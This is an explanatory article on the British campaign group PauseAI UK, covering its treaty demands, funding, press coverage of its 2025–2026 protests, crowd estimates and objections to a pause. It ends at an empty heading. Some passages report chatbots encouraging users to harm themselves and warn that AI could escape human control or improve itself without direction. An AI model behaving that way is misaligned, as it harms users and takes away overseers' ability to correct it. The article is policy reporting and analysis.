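# PauseAI UK in the British press and public debate

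## What PauseAI UK is and what it asks for

PauseAI UK is a British group that campaigns for a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It wants governments to agree internationally to stop developing more powerful frontier systems until people can build and govern them safely. Existing systems could carry on, and so could narrow ones that do a single kind of task. The group's gravest worry is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. It is the national branch of PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups that began in the Netherlands in 2023, and it works mainly through street protests, letters to politicians and briefings for members of Parliament.

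### Origins, people and money

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about AI. The network's first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The first British protest took place the same year outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two people attended, Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, as Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* for the Camden New Journal, a local London newspaper.

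Miller is now the director. He studied mathematics, worked as a software engineer and spent more than four years on technical AI safety research. He is also doing a doctorate at Oxford. He volunteered for two and a half years before the campaign paid him, and until about mid-2025 he ran the British branch largely alone. Matilda da Rui has since joined as deputy director. The board has four members: Miller, Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the AI alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock.

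PauseAI Global, the network's coordinating body, describes the network in its March 2026 charter as a federation of informal local groups and more formal national chapters that share a message but keep "significant local autonomy" (PauseAI Global, 2026). PauseAI US is not part of this federation and runs independently. A statement by one part of the network therefore does not automatically commit the others, and may not reflect what the British branch wants Britain to do.

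The size of the branch depends on whether one counts volunteers, sign-ups or people at events. In mid-2026 Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 more would come to events fairly reliably. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Foot reported that "tens of thousands" of people signed up to the campaign within days, but gave no source for the figure. Signing up takes little effort, so turnout is probably the better guide to active support. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at PauseAI's 21 November rally, which the campaign called its largest, at around 1,000.

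PauseAI UK runs on a small budget of about £100,000 a year, all of which PauseAI Global paid until the end of June 2026. The parent body had itself relied on outside funding, and in 2025 it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. National chapters now have to raise their own funds. In a mid-2026 appeal, PauseAI UK reported that it had raised about £13,000 from individual donors over two months and had reserves for around three months at minimal spending. Donations at that rate would come to about £78,000 a year, somewhat short of its usual costs. These figures predate the September surge.

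Much of the funding offered to PauseAI UK came on condition that the donor not be named publicly, and the branch decided, with some reluctance, to accept such gifts. Anyone giving more than £10,000 must explain where the money comes from and declare major financial interests in AI. The board checks donations before accepting them, but outsiders cannot verify its checks.

### The demand

The branch stated its position most plainly in 2026, after Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that a pause would leave the technology for other nations to exploit. PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wants countries to halt frontier development together and resume only when there is "clear consensus" that people can build and govern such systems safely. Miller added that no serious advocate wants Britain to shut down its AI industry alone, and that Britain,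 which hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, should lead the negotiations.

The international network's treaty proposal explains how a pause would work. The February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025) calls for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training a large new model (the stage at which it acquires its abilities from data) and again before releasing it. The agency could allow the training of powerful general systems only if their safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI accepts that researchers may never find a way to guarantee it, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI Global's charter, however, says the movement does not want AI development to stop permanently. The two statements are consistent only if one reads the pause as lasting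 until a condition is met, with no fixed end date.

The British branch also proposes that a sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of any superhuman system, which would give bargaining power to states that fear exclusion from the benefits. Once researchers had solved the safety problem, the agency would control any such system before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. This would give one institution a great deal of power, but PauseAI argues that it would be worse for a single company or country to hold it.

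Enforcement relies on monitoring hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a few countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, control crucial stages of their production. Inspectors could track chips from the factory, visit data centres and monitor electricity use, and governments could reward whistleblowers. PauseAI UK leaves the detailed drafting to others, in particular the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use (FLOP), and suggests monitoring runs above 10^22 and banning those above 10^24.

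PauseAI acknowledges a weakness in this plan. Better chips and algorithms keep making training cheaper, and the campaign expects that one day a few thousand dollars, or perhaps even a home computer, could be enough to train a potentially superintelligent model. Counting chips in data centres would then achieve little. For that stage, PauseAI proposes that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting hardware improvements, which goes much further than pausing a few laboratories.

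PauseAI UK and the international network differ somewhat on a unilateral pause, a halt by one country or company while others continue. PauseAI UK says it does not ask for one. Yet PauseAI (2024), in an earlier version of the network's treaty proposal, wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", chiefly meaning the United States, and the 2025 version keeps the sentence. Both versions also concede that no country or company will hold back for long if its rivals do not, which is why they call for a treaty. The branch's own statement is the right one to judge it by, though a reader of the international proposal could reasonably think the branch supports a unilateral pause.

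The campaign also makes smaller requests that need no foreign partner. It wants a British law making AI developers liable for harm their systems enable, which it considers the most useful legislation the country could realistically pass soon. It has also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would send reports of cyberattacks using AI in novel ways to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. It asks company heads for a pause in principle, meaning a public statement that they would pause if all the others did so under verification. In a press release of 28 February, PauseAI (2026) credited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with making such a statement and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

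### Two test cases

PauseAI gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example of something its treaty does not target. The 2025 proposal counts a model as general if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect it to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A model trained to find tumours on scans would normally meet none of these conditions. However, PauseAI also suggests that the agency approve every new training run above a certain size, for example a billion parameters, whether or not the system is general. An unusually large scan-reading model might therefore need a permit, even though the pause would not forbid it. A hospital that used a general-purpose model to read its scans could keep the version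 it had but might wait a long time for the next one.

The proposal would more clearly cover the next general-purpose model from a large laboratory. A model has to meet only one of the three conditions, and this one would certainly meet the exam condition. Its developer would have to guarantee its safety before training began. PauseAI believes nobody can currently do that, so the model would not be built.

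The thresholds are now out of date, however. OpenAI's GPT-4 roughly met the 86 per cent threshold in 2023, and models well behind the frontier now exceed it. Read literally, the definition would stop a lot of new models that few people consider dangerous. The British branch's wording, "only the most powerful AI systems", is narrower and probably closer to what the campaign means, but someone else would have to decide which systems qualify.

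### Why the campaign expects a loss of control

The argument starts from how developers make these systems. *The Story of AI Might Be This* (Miller, 2026) explains that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train a network with hundreds of billions of parameters on vast amounts of data and find out afterwards what it does, often by accident. AI companies have had strong commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from encouraging users to kill themselves, and have hired many researchers, but chatbots have still done it. Miller concludes that negligence is only part of the explanation, because getting AI to reliably do what its makers intend is an unsolved scientific problem. A system more capable than any human could have the same kind of flaw, and people might then be unable to correct it. PauseAI also quotes a House of Lords Library briefing on a less noticeable way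 to lose control, the possibility that people stop exercising proper oversight because a system's decisions have become too opaque, complex or fast to follow.

The failures of today's chatbots are decent evidence that developers cannot reliably control them. The claim that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe needs further support, and for that the campaign relies heavily on expert opinion. Miller cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 per cent. In PauseAI's February press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, says that most experts put it between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That condition may account for some of the gap. Miller's own view is bleaker than the survey median, and he told Foot that without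 a pause a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade was "somewhat optimistic". But he regards even 5 per cent as unacceptable, so the case for a pause does not depend on the higher figures.

### Publicity and the two routes to influence

In a June 2026 account of its strategy, PauseAI UK describes a more measured tone than is usual in activism, positive imagery and a strict commitment to non-violence. Many members had never campaigned before, which the group considers an advantage because journalists find such protesters more interesting and people who dislike politics may find them easier to join. The group also keeps out of party politics. Individual volunteers can be more emotional. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics degree at Leicester on hold to campaign. She believes extinction could come within two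 years and says she cries about it a few times a week.

PauseAI UK argues that having its demand in its name makes it harder to soften that demand to win allies, as campaigners are often tempted to do. It also chooses to focus on future AI over present harms, meaning damage attributed to AI already in use, such as job losses or the copying of artists' work. Pull the Plug, a British campaign founded in late 2025, focuses more on present harms, and the two groups have marched together. PauseAI UK does talk about job automation and autonomous weapons, which people find easier to picture, but treats them as early points on a spectrum that ends in extinction.

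The campaign's theory of how it will gain supporters is more unusual. It does not consider persuading the public its particular strength and leaves most of that work to other organisations. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people cross their threshold, search for a group that shares their concern and find PauseAI because of its obvious name. On this theory, AI companies' own progress brings in supporters, and accidents bring them in faster. PauseAI has a "Warning Shot Protocol", a call for supporters to mobilise at once after an alarming event. Pause AI West of England, a new regional group, tied its launch to the protocol's first use, which followed news of a powerful Anthropic model. The rush of sign-ups in September roughly fits the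 theory, although one episode cannot show how many of those people will stay.

The group hopes to turn this concern into influence in either of two ways, and is pursuing both. One is an organised lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, modelled on the American sugar industry's. Twenty volunteers in each constituency would write to their MP's office and attend meetings together. (Across 650 constituencies, that would take 13,000 people.) After a serious AI incident, the volunteers would press every major newspaper to mention a global pause, and would protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations.

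Small parts of this lobby already exist. In *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK*, a supporter who had never contacted an MP before describes how the campaign supplied a policy briefing, an open letter and an online tool that finds the right MP and drafts the email. The MP agreed to a meeting. More than 60 politicians signed the group's 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Miller believes that three MPs used the campaign's notes in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the campaign had proposed. Two MPs and one peer attended a documentary screening in Parliament. Miller has estimated the chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20 per cent with the staff and funding of mid-2026, and about 50 per cent with a staff of ten. These estimates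 count anyone who gives five hours a month as a volunteer.

The other hope is a mass movement. In this scenario, the protests keep growing, new groups form in every major city, and then a large but survivable AI catastrophe makes the danger vivid to millions of people. PauseAI UK announces a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister commits to negotiating a global pause. The campaign very roughly estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, growing from 1,000 people in November 2026 to a million would take nearly six years, so the plan depends on the catastrophe for most of the growth. Miller, while very unsure, has put the chance of such a warning at about 30 per cent.

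## How the press has reported PauseAI UK

Between June 2025 and November 2026, reporting on PauseAI UK spread from a London local paper to American magazines, British business papers and foreign news agencies, while the crowds at its events grew from a few dozen people to about 1,000. Reporters seldom quoted independent critics of the campaign, and when they included a response, it usually came from a Google spokesperson. Paywalled newspapers and broadcast bulletins are hard to search, so a survey of freely available articles probably understates how much the national press has covered the group.

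### The protest at Google DeepMind, June 2025

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross to protest against Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report in March. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary promises to test models, report the results and disclose any involvement by governments or other outsiders. In its call to the protest, PauseAI (2025) asked Google to define when a model counts as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports and name each model's outside testers. It said its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI, and accepted that the models available then were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction.

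The Islington Tribune gave its readers a starker message. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* opened with the campaigners' fear that AI could wipe everybody out. It then quoted Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and warned that AI would "kill you and your kids" unless governments regulated it in time, before turning to Google's broken promises and job losses. This was a fair account of what people said at the protest. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told the paper that everyone dying was "an incredibly likely scenario". But the article left out the three requests, so a reader could not have known how modest the immediate demand was.

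The only opposing comment came from a Google DeepMind spokesperson, who said the company was committed to developing AI safely and would keep providing information about its models. The statement did not address the missing report. Loubser quoted nobody who doubted the extinction claim.

The paper had followed the campaign since the two-man protest of 2023, which also took place in the area it covers. The 2025 crowd was still small, and many of the protesters may have come from abroad, because PauseAI had brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to London that month for its first training conference.

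### The letter to Demis Hassabis, August 2025

Two months later PauseAI UK put the same three requests, word for word, into an open letter to Demis Hassabis and asked politicians to sign it. Harry Booth broke the story in TIME on 29 August, the day the letter was published. The politicians changed how the press treated the campaign. Booth's article was about whether a large company had kept its word, and it quoted a former defence secretary and a bishop. The dangers it described were that AI could help terrorists design a pathogen or hackers attack infrastructure. It did not mention extinction, although PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) cited leading researchers who put the chance of it at 10 per cent or more.

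Booth also checked the accusation, which makes this the most informative article in the run. Google had published a model card, a document describing a model and its testing, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the card had only a short section on safety. A fuller version followed on 28 April and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after the public release, which was new information and supported the campaign's complaint.

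Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and others had tested the model. Both sides could be right about the facts, because they disagreed about what "deployed" means. A Google manager had called the March release experimental, with full safety documentation to follow at the proper launch. According to the letter, anything the whole public can use has been deployed, and Google had by then offered the model to all its free users. On that ordinary meaning, testing by AISI after the release came too late to count as testing before deployment. However, Google had committed to outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so it was not clearly obliged to give AISI early access.

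*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), in the American business magazine Fortune, covered the letter the same day and included a similar statement from Google. Nolan pointed out that Meta and OpenAI had done much the same, and Booth pointed to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Miller told TIME that the campaign had picked Google because it was close by. Both articles put the Seoul summit in February 2024, but it took place in May.

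The two magazines counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI now lists 63. "Lawmakers" is accurate but may suggest that the letter had more support in the House of Commons than it did. Fourteen of the signatories were MPs, 22 sat in the House of Lords (two as bishops) and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More importantly, they asked for transparency, not a pause, so their signatures don't show that they support one.

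PauseAI UK has since pointed out that, a couple of months after the letter, Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. Google could have had other reasons, including the press questions that preceded the letter.

### The King's Cross march, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered the march, which suggests that interest in the campaign had spread beyond its local paper. The two organisers had different concerns, and accounts of the march differ considerably depending on which group the writer focused on.

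PauseAI's own press release led with its call for a pause in principle. In the same release, a Pull the Plug spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives without asking them. MLex, read mostly by regulatory specialists, reported the joint statement in *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), listing citizens' assemblies and a global pause together. The activist outlet Real Media described Pull the Plug as a new people's movement that had joined forces with PauseAI, and summed up the aim as regulation.

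The most detailed of these accounts, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* in Transformer, a publication that follows AI policy, focuses on the mix of people who took part. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag about it. Many marchers raised data centres and their water use. That week's biggest AI story was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it.

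Transformer quoted no opponent of the march, but it did report one marcher's doubts. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was sceptical that any model yet had catastrophic abilities but came because the pace of development alarmed him. The reporter also called the turnout tiny by the standards of London protests and wondered whether such a broad coalition would stay together.

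The Spectator ran an openly hostile column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026). It described marchers who chanted on command like robots, held up an ambulance and booed nuclear power like cavemen howling at an eclipse. Evans argued that new technology creates more work than it destroys, noting that experts in the 1970s had expected the silicon chip to abolish most jobs by 1999. This argument addresses unemployment but not the campaign's main fear. Evans did report a chant that "Big AI" would kill everyone, but responded only with a closing joke that most of the marchers could not wait to die. The column conveyed that some people in King's Cross disliked robots and wanted regulation, but it named neither organiser and never mentioned a pause.

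Evans and the Transformer reporter apparently listened to the same lecturer. One described her as the woman who beat Apple in court, and the other as a bore whose talk on attention spans set the crowd chatting. Evans was writing comedy, but his details about the event are still useful, including his estimate of the crowd. He also reported that the speaker who warmed up the crowd attacked "tech bros". PauseAI UK itself was uneasy about that term, and its use on the march set off a long argument in the group's chat.

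Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), by a media volunteer who took part, was much warmer than Evans's coverage. She described the pause as a collective intake of breath by people who had nothing against technology. But this blurred the demand, because it sounds closer to a general wish to slow down than to a treaty on training runs.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the September protest

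The largest change in coverage of PauseAI UK began when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 9 September 2026. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about AI that helps to build ever more powerful successors.

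Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but their announcements reached fewer people. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg thought the argument had hardly changed, but Coxon's colleagues backed him at once, politicians responded within about two days, and anger over data centres had made the public more willing to listen. The evidence about data centres is American, so it explains the British reaction less well.

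Lichtenberg's other explanation applies more widely. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is no evidence that he was right. The view count also doesn't show what his readers concluded, since it includes people who laughed at the post as well as people who joined PauseAI after seeing it. Readership figures for newspaper articles about the campaign have the same limitation.

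The tone of British reporting changed because the source of the warning changed. In 2025 a reporter who wanted to mention extinction had to quote a protester, and then gave the company a reply. Now the company's own staff were making the claim. *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, in the business paper City AM, and *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), in the left-wing outlet Novara Media, read much alike despite coming from opposite ends of the political press. Neither quoted a researcher who thought the danger overblown, though City AM included Hubinger's remark that current models pose little risk, which Williamson left out. Both mentioned the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, City AM through a politician's letter and Williamson through Coxon's denial.

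Neither article mentioned PauseAI, nor did Lichtenberg. Meanwhile, Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to the prime minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence and stressed that he did not want a ban on innovation. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards. These stories made PauseAI UK's fear respectable in Westminster, but they are weaker evidence of support for a pause, because safeguards and a treaty can both fall well short of one.

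The campaign first appeared in this coverage the following week, when it held an emergency protest outside Downing Street. Foot presented the protest as a breakthrough for a group that had been warning people for three years, and Miller said that the message had suddenly clicked. Foot mentioned unnamed sceptics who suspected marketing or superpower brinkmanship, and let Miller reply. The article also included a government response of sorts, from a speech that Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, made to the Trades Union Congress on the day Foot gave for the protest. Haigh said that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology and was ready to work with other countries. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) focused on Hubinger's estimate and reported in its subheading that experts remained split on how likely the danger was and when it might come.

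Foot made an important error in writing of a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years, which run to 2036, so Foot's date is about six years too early. Miller's reply, as Foot quoted it, contains no date. IBTimes UK gave the period correctly.

The two outlets also give different dates for the protest. Foot's article, published on Friday 18 September, put it on Tuesday, which was the 15th, while IBTimes UK gave Wednesday 16 September. Foot's date is probably more reliable, because Foot spoke to Miller at the protest and illustrated the story with photographs from the Downing Street gates, whereas IBTimes UK used a stock picture.

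It is also unclear whether the "tens of thousands" of new sign-ups were British or worldwide. Foot gave the figure straight after a sentence about PauseAI UK, which makes it sound British, but attributed the sign-ups only to "the campaign". A worldwide total seems more likely, because the wider network is active in more than 14 countries and Coxon's post reached people around the world. Even 20,000 British sign-ups would be about 20 times the highest estimate for the November march.

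By October the campaign was getting sympathetic magazine coverage. Huck opened its long read on resistance to AI with Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who had helped to organise the emergency protest. After a few paragraphs the writer, Ginnia Cheng, told readers to forget killer robots and turned to job cuts, artists' work and the electricity that data centres use. This reversed the path PauseAI UK has in mind, in which concern about present harms leads people to worry about extinction.

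### The march to Downing Street, November 2026

On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street. This time it was the main organiser, so reporters no longer had to cover two campaigns at once, but their reports still differed about what it wanted. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, said in both its headline and its text that the marchers wanted stricter regulation. It described placards calling AI the stupidest way to die, and added that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had recommended an AI law and an independent regulator. Its readers could have concluded that the march was a call for ordinary legislation.

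The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS explained the demand more accurately. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that PauseAI UK wanted an international treaty to temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models. A demonstrator compared this with the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. To show what Britain has at stake, the reporter cited a government study that found 130,400 AI-related jobs in 2025, up 51 per cent in a year, and £33.6 billion in revenue. Neither article quoted a critic, a minister or a company, and these figures were the closest either came to a counter-argument.

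This march is easy to confuse with one held two weeks later, on 5 December, when Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a "March Against The Machines" from the same starting point, also towards Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons for the march. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported hundreds of people outside the BBC that day. Mills covered both events in one article, and Extinction Rebellion had already used the December march's name for its account of the February march. An undated photograph or a reference to "the London AI march" could therefore relate to any of the three marches.

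### How many people came

Only some of the reports give a figure for the crowd, and none of them explains how anybody counted.

| Event | Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Transformer | A few dozen | The protest |
| 28 February 2026 | Evans | 100 | The opening rally |
| 28 February 2026 | Transformer | About 300 | The peak |
| 28 February 2026 | Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly afterwards |
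| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI | More than 300 | The march |
| 28 February 2026 | Extinction Rebellion UK | Thousands | The march |
| 21 November 2026 | Anadolu Agency | Hundreds | The march |
| 21 November 2026 | CiudadCCS | About 1,000 | The march |
| 21 November 2026 | Mills | Around 1,000 | The rally |

Most of the February figures are compatible because they cover different parts of the day. People join a march along the way, so 100 at the opening rally could have grown to 300 at the peak. With some leaving and others arriving, 500 could have taken part over the whole day. The claim of "thousands" is not compatible with the other figures. It comes from a participant, and the organisers, who have every reason to count generously, claimed far fewer. The best estimate is about 300 marchers.

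The November figures differ less than they seem to, since a reporter who saw 900 people could fairly write either "hundreds" or "about 1,000". The two higher figures may also share a source, perhaps the organisers, in which case they count as one estimate. An estimate of 700 to 1,000 seems reasonable. The campaign's seven-month doubling rule would have given a little over 700.

PauseAI UK's own following probably grew faster than these totals suggest. PauseAI UK says Pull the Plug's supporters made up half of the February march, so about 150 people would have come for PauseAI UK. If most of the November marchers came for PauseAI, its turnout grew roughly five- to sevenfold in nine months. Coxon resigned between the two marches.

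## Objections to a pause and the campaign's replies

The case against PauseAI UK comes mostly from a minister's speech, magazine commentary and blog posts. Most of the critics argued against a pause in general, or against warnings from AI company staff. Only two, a blogger who joined the February march and a filmmaker who supports the campaign, wrote about the group itself.

### Rivals would gain

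In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave in April 2026 as Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall rejected calls to "Pause AI", including some in Parliament, though she did not name PauseAI UK. She argued that nations pull ahead by mastering the "defining currency" of their age, which was once navies and railways. She believes it is now AI, which will decide who has the richest economies and the strongest armies. If Britain stopped, she argued, other countries would carry on, and Britain would lose its say over a technology that was coming anyway. She therefore called a pause a "double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests.

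Miller replies that no serious advocate wants Britain to stop alone. That removes her main premise, since the rivals would stop too under a treaty. But somebody would still have to get countries to sign the treaty and check that they obeyed it.

One of Kendall's own figures suggests that checking compliance is feasible. Five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, she said, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier, so there would be relatively few owners to inspect. It is harder to verify what the chips are doing. The pause would allow companies to run existing models on the same hardware that can train new ones, so inspectors would need access to the machines or their records.

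Progress that needs no giant training run would be even harder to police. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a November letter to the prime minister from two directors of AISI, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way". Inspectors could probably spot a huge new training cluster, but they might well miss a better method that AI systems had found inside a company.

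Britain has some means of starting negotiations on a pause. It chairs the international network of AI security institutes, hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. Britain could therefore put a pause on the agenda, but could not secure one without American and Chinese agreement.

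The government has moved some way towards the campaign since Kendall spoke. In September Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress that there were "clearly huge risks" to national security and society without the right guard-rails, Foot reported. She was arguing for safeguards, which need not include a pause.

The same month, ministers rejected a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. About 70 parliamentarians, including 15 former ministers, had asked Burnham to back it as they pressed him for safeguards. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government considered the bill the wrong approach. The rejection is weak evidence of what ministers think of PauseAI UK's treaty, because the bill proposed a domestic ban rather than a treaty and another campaign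 group, ControlAI, had published the politicians' letter. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he will use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and bad actors should not get hold of the technology.

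A pause is not on this list, but the first guardrail could come close to one. AISI thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and its directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" these methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If the compact required developers to prove that people could control a system before they built it, they would have to stop, much as PauseAI UK wants. Burnham's announcement leaves open whether the compact would require this or only ask developers to work towards control, which would let them carry on.

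### The warnings are alarmist or a marketing stunt

Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Miller told Foot that he wished the danger were a hoax. He called the suspicion understandable but wrong, because many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk.

Jacob Coxon's finances are better evidence that the warnings are sincere. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Publicity that made AI look powerful might raise their value, but a pause would probably lower it, so his resignation makes little sense as marketing. The charge of marketing fits PauseAI UK even less well. It sells no AI, although like any campaign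 it gains members and donations when people are frightened.

Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered no proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave him credit for giving up his shares but wrote that he had named no project that could be shut down and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that he had revealed nothing that was not already public.

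These complaints were about Coxon. PauseAI UK does have an answer to Forlini's main question, which was what anyone is supposed to do, but as an outside group it has no inside evidence either and relies on published tests. When PauseAI answered Kendall, it cited AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kendall herself had said that AISI tested and verified Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking abilities. A public body with no product to sell had therefore confirmed claims that could easily have sounded like hype, though being able to break into a network is still far from being able to kill everyone.

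In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the American computer scientist Cal Newport argues on technical grounds that extinction risk is overstated. He was answering Anthropic's staff and did not discuss PauseAI UK. In his account, an AI agent is an ordinary program that describes a goal and the current situation to a language model, asks for the next step, carries it out and repeats the cycle. He says millions of software developers use such agents safely, and that agents become dangerous when their makers supply hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, put few limits on what the program may do and leave it running for days unsupervised.

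Newport concludes that the danger comes from a narrow class of systems, which companies could stop building while losing almost no revenue. He does not believe these agents can become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too uneven and limited.

Newport spends only a sentence on that last step, although the case against extinction depends on it. AISI's letter also gives a reason to doubt it. If companies use AI to build better models, the limits of today's models may not last. Newport still expects these agents to do a great deal of harm and wants companies to stop developing them, so he too favours a halt, though a much smaller one than PauseAI UK wants.

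The campaign mostly answers doubts about extinction by citing experts, but some of these citations are weaker evidence than they seem. It quotes Stuart Russell telling members of the European Parliament that eight out of ten top AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence to lead to a loss of control, but losing control of AI need not mean extinction. It also cites a declaration by hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The declaration gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably have signed it.

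The two AISI directors' view is probably the closest to a neutral British one. They are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This rebuts the charge that it is all a stunt, but it does not support odds of extinction as high as Miller's.

### A pause would cost growth and useful technology

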